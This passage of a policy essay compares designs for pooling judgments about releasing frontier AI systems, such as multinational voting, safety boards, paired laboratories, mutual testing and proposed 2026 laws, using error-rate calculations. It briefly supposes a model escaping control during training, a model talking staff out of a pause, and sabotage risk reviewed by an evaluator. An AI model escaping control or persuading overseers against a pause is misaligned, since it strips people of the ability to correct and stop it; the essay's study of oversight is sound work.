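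Kokotajlo's remedy is to make the project's capabilities and safety arguments public and let at least 10,000 outside researchers study its models. He expects this to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The outsiders might improve a pooled estimate very little if they shared many of the insiders' errors.

One person may be enough to expose a specific flaw, if that person can demonstrate it. Suppose each researcher independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spotting the flaw. Three dozen researchers would have about a 3.5% chance of finding it, while 10,000 would almost certainly find it. Openness therefore helps most with mistakes that an outsider can prove, as Tegmark and Bostrom did, and less with disagreements about how to weigh uncertain evidence.

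Someone must also act on what the outsiders find. Kokotajlo accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions, though after hearing a wider range of views. One respondent to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubts that openness would change who ends up with power, because whoever chooses the system's goals would hold it either way. This objection is serious if openness is meant to share power, but weaker if it is meant to catch mistakes.

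Secrecy and having a single project are also separate problems. CERN was the only organisation building a collider of that power, but its safety arguments were public, so outsiders could examine them. During the Second World War, the American and British bomb programmes were both secret, but each corrected the other's mistakes. The Americans spent two years considering a type of uranium bomb that would have fizzled, until the British pointed out the problem in 1941. The Americans corrected the British, who had wrongly ruled out graphite for use in reactors. German scientists made the same mistake and never found out. They relied instead on heavy water, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged Germany's only supply.

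Even between allies, one official could block the exchange of information. Lyman Briggs, who led the early American programme, kept a crucial British report from his own scientists for five months. They learned of it only after Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. Kokotajlo fears this kind of bottleneck, and in this case it took someone from a separate project to get past it.

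A project that is secret and alone has no public critics and no other team to correct it. But a second secret project helps only if the two share what they know, and AI projects in rival countries might not. The Soviet programme also had a mistaken reactor design, and it discovered the error only by spying.

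## Rules that make a pooled judgment binding

A pooled estimate changes nothing unless it binds the most optimistic developer. In the five-developer example, the estimates averaged −0.8, and only the developer at +0.3 wanted to release the system. That developer will release it if it can ignore the average.

An agreement that covers most developers may therefore achieve little. Suppose four of the five commit to obeying a majority vote and the fifth doesn't. If the fifth is no more optimistic than the others, the chance of a wrong go-ahead falls from 57.8% to 17.0%, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the fifth developer's mistakes. If all five commit, the chance falls to 3.1%. But if developers can leave the agreement after seeing their own test results, any that wants to go ahead will leave, and the chance stays at 57.8%.

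Bostrom and colleagues suggest that countries voting on a plan to cool the planet might fairly exclude one that intends to go ahead whatever the result, since it would influence the others without giving up any freedom of its own. Exclusion might encourage countries to commit to the result, but it wouldn't stop that country from acting. A rule can also fail to cover people nobody thought to include. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept the secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it.

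A pooled judgment binds the most optimistic developer only if somebody can stop that developer, such as through a law, control of its funding or a switch in its data centre. Whoever holds that power also needs their own evidence, or they can only approve or reject someone else's estimate.

### Nine governments and one project

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes an Intelsat-style project with nine founding countries. Each country's votes would depend on its investment, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

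Suppose for now that only the number of founders matters, and that each judges independently and as accurately as one of the five developers. Requiring six approvals leads to a wrong go-ahead about 0.1% of the time and a wrong refusal about 4% of the time. With five, each mistake happens 0.7% of the time. By Sah and Stiglitz's method, six is the best number when the expected harm from bad systems is between about 5 and 149 times the expected benefit from good ones.

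The American share of the votes makes wrong refusals much more common. The other members together hold 48%, so no major decision can pass without the United States. If a deployment needs approval from the United States and at least five other founders, the project refuses 18% of systems worth +1, mostly because the United States misjudges them.

These figures also assume that the nine governments' errors are independent. In practice, all nine would probably read a safety report written by the company that built the system. If that report accounted for half of the variance in each government's error, the chance of a wrong go-ahead under the six-approval rule would rise from about 0.1% to 5.9%. If the governments relied only on the report, they would always agree and would make either mistake as often as a lone developer.

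| Rule for deploying a system | Wrong go-ahead when V = −1 | Wrong refusal when V = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any six of nine, judging independently | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| The United States and at least five others, judging independently | 0.06% | 18.0% |
| All nine, judging independently | under 0.001% | 78.9% |
| Any six of nine, half of error variance from a shared report | 5.9% | 14.6% |
| Any six of nine, all relying only on a shared report | 15.9% | 15.9% |

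The draft treaty attached to the plan is weaker than the plan itself because it requires two-thirds of the votes but not the founders' separate approval. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would belong to all countries in good standing, and other countries and companies could buy the last 23% in stages, though companies would get no votes. If unsold shares carried no votes either, the United States would start with 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, which is enough to deploy a system by itself.

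Starting a training run isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently approve one with its simple majority. The run would have to follow a safety policy that had passed with two-thirds of the votes. But if a model could escape control during training, the founders' vote on deployment might come too late.

Forethought's plan also has physical safeguards. It would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, perhaps using Shamir's secret sharing, a mathematical method that makes the parts useless until a set number of holders combine them. If that number were six, five governments could not run the model on their own. But once six had combined their parts, whoever ran the data centre might be able to copy the result.

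Leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. If each country used its switch whenever its own estimate was negative, a single pessimistic government could undo the vote, which is another case of the reversed curse. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept such switches and suggests a milder version, in which each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

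### Checks inside a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a different set of rules for a project that the American government runs alone. Technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough, before training a model, before refining it, before using it internally and whenever they gave it new permissions. A board of technical experts would decide, and consequential decisions would need a supermajority.

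If a five-member board required four votes for approval and its members judged independently, it would approve 0.3% of harmful systems and refuse 18.1% of good ones. But all five members would read a safety case written by the team that wanted to proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan partly addresses this by creating a risk monitoring team, whose only job would be to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. A separate audit team would look for ways the project's safety methods could fail. Both teams could add their own estimates, but they would work for the same project as the developers and use much of the same evidence.

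The board could draw on outside judgment if its members came from independent research groups, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests. It would also need legal power to make its judgment binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites, can make recommendations that the Energy Department must answer but may reject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to go further and let the AI board forbid a training run.

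Under the same plan, even junior technical staff could briefly stop a training run. They would contact a designated colleague, who would not interact with the model, so that it couldn't talk them out of the pause. Extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say. A similar rule in Toyota's factories lets anyone on the production line stop the line if they suspect a fault.

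Letting one person veto a system is sensible if the veto triggers only a short pause that others review. If 20 engineers each had a 15.9% chance of wrongly suspecting a good system, at least one would stop it 96.8% of the time. That would be a disaster if the pause were permanent, but an hour's delay does very little harm, and reviewers can correct most of the false alarms. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that somemight use the veto for sabotage, which is another reason to keep the initial pause short.

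The space shuttle's engineers had better estimates than their managers but no way to make the managers act on them. For slower disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. Ideally, its members come from outside the employee's chain of command. In the AI project, a representative could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee could appeal. The panel would have to try to settle the question, whereas an ordinary reporting channel lets managers note an objection and proceed.

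### Two weapons laboratories

The American nuclear weapons programme has a stronger form of internal review. Since 1952 it has had two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, and scientists at each review the other's work. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so both laboratories now depend heavily on computer models to judge whether ageing weapons remain safe and reliable. Each laboratory has written its own models.

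A reviewer at the other laboratory can therefore redo an analysis with different tools instead of only reading the result. If the two estimates were equally good and fully independent, averaging them would halve the chance of a mistake, as a second developer's opinion would. The gain is probably smaller because the laboratories use records of the same past tests and hire people with similar training.

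The second laboratory already existed when Los Alamos misjudged the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb in 1954, so having two laboratories is not enough. Someone at the other one has to examine the assumption that is wrong. Still, the arrangement partly answers Sah and Stiglitz, who doubted that a single organisation could keep its internal teams independent. The government has kept both laboratories for more than 70 years, each with its own director, staff and reputation to protect. An AI project could copy this by giving two teams separate models and tests, though it would have to pay for much of the work twice.

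### Scientists who agreed to stop

Separate organisations have sometimes obeyed a joint decision without a law requiring them to. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Scientists there agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

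Many researchers pooled their judgment in the guidelines, though they had little direct evidence about the danger. They accepted a definite delay to avoid a harm that might not occur. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for its grants in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the danger came to seem smaller.

The moratorium had advantages that an agreement between AI companies would lack. It lasted only months, most of the scientists depended on public grants and their colleagues' good opinion, and no large industry yet stood to lose money. A company that delays an AI system may lose customers to a rival, and some safety frameworks have allowed a developer to relax its own safeguards after a rival's release.

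Bostrom and colleagues also mention an agreement in which scientific journals promised to screen papers for information that someone could misuse and to seek outside advice. The promise had no legal force, but it may still have helped, because authors need journals more than AI companies need one another's approval.

### When countries want different things

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), the economist Martin Weitzman designed a voting rule for actions that any one country could take alone. He considered cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, which could be so cheap that the country wanting the most cooling would set the temperature for everyone.

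Weitzman proposed that any increase in cooling should need a supermajority. The reasoning is easiest to follow if each country's loss grows in proportion to the distance between the actual level and the one it wants. Let a be a country's loss from each unit of too little cooling and b its loss from each unit of too much. If a share s of countries want more, another unit helps them by s × a in total and hurts the others by (1 − s) × b. It does more good than harm when

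s > b / (a + b)

An increase in cooling should need two-thirds of the votes if too much cooling is twice as harmful as too little, and 90% if it is nine times as harmful.

The countries in this model disagree because they want different things, whereas the five developers want the same thing and disagree about the facts. This greatly affects how many votes to require. Suppose bad outcomes matter 20 times as much as good ones. Weitzman's formula then requires about 95% approval, which in a group of nine means everyone. If the nine were instead making independent estimates of the same value, six approvals would be best, because six people are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

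When governments vote on an AI system, one might oppose its release because it doubts the safety tests, and another because it expects its workers to lose their jobs. A two-thirds rule could be too strict for the first kind of disagreement and too lenient for the second. Weitzman's rule also provides no way to stop a country that loses the vote from acting anyway.

### Testing one another's systems

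In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some safeguards switched off. They published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of whether models invent facts, while its own models answered more questions but made more mistakes.

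Each company used tests that the other had not designed, so the tests produced new evidence rather than a second opinion on existing evidence. However, the companies compete for the same customers, and each may have had reason to find faults in the other's models or to avoid a quarrel. The tests could not have prevented a mistaken decision to release a model, because all the models were already public and neither company could make the other withdraw one.

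Outside reviewers of a developer's risk report can examine the whole argument, including private information, but may depend heavily on the developer's evidence. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. A reviewer can catch faulty reasoning, but if Anthropic's tests had missed a dangerous behaviour, METR might well have missed it too.

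Government institutes can run their own tests, which give the public an estimate that doesn't depend on a company's tests. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack. But the institute needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and it has no legal power to stop a release.

### A company with owners around the world

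Bostrom's open investment model would let people and governments around the world buy shares in one or more AI companies. Some shares might carry one vote each and others 10 or 1,000. The shares with the most votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. The host government, probably the American one, could still forbid a product or halt development.

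Widening the ownership wouldn't add many estimates of the danger. Most shareholders would know only what the company told them, and they would profit from going ahead. The real second judgment would come from the host government. If the company and the government both had to approve a system, they would work like Sah and Stiglitz's two reviewers who must agree, and would rarely let a harmful one through as long as they judged independently. But Bostrom expects that AI could develop too quickly for ordinary regulation, so the government might have to work unusually closely with the company, perhaps by placing officials inside it. Those officials would be better informed, but they might also come to share the company's mistakes, which would make their approval a weaker check.

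Bostrom also describes data centres that would shut down unless enough countries kept sending them coded messages. The threshold could be set so that any two-thirds of the countries could stop the company, but no single country could. This is mainly meant to protect foreign investors if the host government tries to seize the company, but the same mechanism could stop a dangerous system.

A two-thirds rule guards against wrong approvals if the votes are needed to start a system, but against wrong shutdowns if they are needed to stop one. If six of nine countries had to agree to shut a system down, they would fail to stop a harmful one 4.1% of the time and wrongly stop a good one 0.1% of the time. The founders' vote has the same error rates with the two mistakes exchanged.

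### Laws proposed in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The tests would cover four dangers: biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development.

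Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law that November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the most advanced AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says companies would have to assess a model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would then run tests, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh thinks this comes close to a licence to train.

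Such a law could make fewer mistakes than a consolidated project. Suppose five developers each judge the same system, and an agency no more accurate than any of them must also approve it. If all six judge independently, a harmful system goes ahead only when the agency and at least one developer misjudge it, which happens 9.2% of the time. A single project relying on one estimate would let a harmful system go ahead 15.9% of the time. Both arrangements refuse about 15.9% of good systems, because almost all the wrongful refusals under the law come from the agency. Even if the six judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a harmful system goes ahead 12.5% of the time under the law, which is still less often than under the single project.

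The agency has to form its own view to achieve this. If it relied entirely on the applying developer's report, it would approve whatever the most optimistic developer wanted, and the chance would return to 57.8%. It would also need to remember its earlier decisions. If it judged each developer's application afresh, with new and independent errors, a harmful system would have several attempts to get through, and the chance would be 12.0% instead of 9.2%.

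Other proposals give the outside judge less power. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that the largest developers would have to give an independent verifier access to their operations and records. Every six months, the verifier would report on whether the company's safety framework and safeguards were adequate. Somewhat smaller developers would need only an auditor to confirm that they had followed their own published framework. Such an auditor would add no estimate of the danger, since a company can fully follow an inadequate framework.

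If a verifier thought a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Stopping a release would therefore require the verifier, the attorney general and the judge all to agree. Suppose that the attorney general always acts on a verifier's warning, and that the verifier and the judge each independently recognise a harmful system 84.1% of the time. A harmful system that a developer wanted to release would still get through 29.2% of the time, compared with 15.9% if it needed one agency's approval. But the verifier and judge would together block only 2.5% of good systems.

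The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed a deadline. Such deadlines would weaken even an agency with the power to block. If the agency in the five-developer example missed half its deadlines, the chance of a wrong go-ahead would rise from 9.2% to 33.5%. The institute suggests that, with only about five leading developers, the government might finish assessments faster by doing them itself than by building a new industry of private assessors.

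### What the critics object to

Voluntary schemes came before any of these laws. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Axios summed up part of its message as "police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

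Anthropic has also acted alone. It gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). It later added a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The evaluators may see problems they would miss in a published report. The wait gives people time to examine the model, but doesn't by itself give them any information about it.

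In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's comparison of such evaluators to bank supervisors, who have an effect because a government can punish a bank that ignores them. Karpf thinks the industry can't restrain itself, and points out that Amodei's concern had not led Anthropic to delay its share sale. Amodei's November proposal partly answers this objection by giving the government power to block a model. An essay that OpenAI's leaders published the same day called for shared limits on AI but, according to Parekh, named no one to enforce them.

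In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's view that federal rules should be a minimum, with states free to go further and companies still liable for harm. But he thinks even the best practices Anthropic hopes others will copy are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law requiring every company to adopt them would give all the companies the same bias, and adding reviewers who apply the same standard wouldn't remove it.

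The power to block also needs limits. ARI, a policy group, says that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases of frontier models, using criteria it has not specified. LawAI, which studies law and AI, objects to blocking releases under legally doubtful powers without giving the company a fair hearing. A government can bind developers this way without pooling anyone's judgment, and outsiders cannot tell whether its decisions rest on separate tests, the companies' reports or politics. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process, which would at least require the agency to explain its decisions.

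Congress may adopt none of this. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Competitors were more receptive to Amodei's earlier plan. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that both Altman and Musk responded favourably to it.

### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that pooled their judgment without a new law would run into antitrust law, which bans many agreements between competitors. If five companies vote to hold back a product, they reduce what customers can buy, and good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

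The companies could argue that an AI catastrophe is a much greater danger than a badly built bridge. But a safety exemption could also protect an agreement to delay a cheaper rival or keep prices high, and a court would find it hard to distinguish such an agreement from a real safety measure. Bostrom's single-company version goes further, since the government might waive antitrust enforcement so that the company could buy its competitors, which would settle the legal problem by eliminating their separate risk judgments.

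Sharing test results carries less legal risk than agreeing on what to release, although competitors would still have to avoid discussing prices and launch plans. An agency could get most of the benefit of pooling by collecting each company's results, running its own tests and making the decision itself. The companies would then be obeying a regulator, so they would not need an agreement among themselves.

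### New estimates or more signatures

| Design | Who estimates the danger | Main evidence | Who can stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat-style vote | Up to nine governments | Probably one shared safety report | The United States alone, or any four founders |
| National project's board | Board and risk monitoring team | The project's own tests | The board, or any technical worker briefly |
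| Paired laboratories | Two technical teams | Partly separate models and analysis | The government that runs both |
| 2025 mutual tests | Two rival companies | Each company's own tests | Only the company that made the model |
| Open investment | The company and its host government | Mostly the company's, unless the government runs tests | Either of them |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | Developer and licensed verifier | Company records and the verifier's own work | A court |
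| Amodei's proposal | Developer and agency or licensed testers | Company assessments and outside tests | The government |

Several of these designs give many people power over a decision but little new evidence to base it on. If nine governments rely on the same safety report, the project makes either mistake 15.9% of the time. If one official averages two independent reports of equal quality, the figure is 7.9%. Commissioning a second report would probably be much easier than negotiating a treaty between nine governments, and it would do more to prevent mistakes.

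The 2025 mutual tests produced separate evidence but could not stop a release. An Intelsat-style vote could stop one, though the voters would probably rely on shared evidence. Paired laboratories and an agency with its own tests come closest to combining separate evidence with the power to stop a release. The agency could still lose its independence if it hired mainly from the companies, copied their tests or used their models to interpret the results. To check for this, it could record its estimate before seeing the developer's, and someone could later count how often both were wrong on the same cases.
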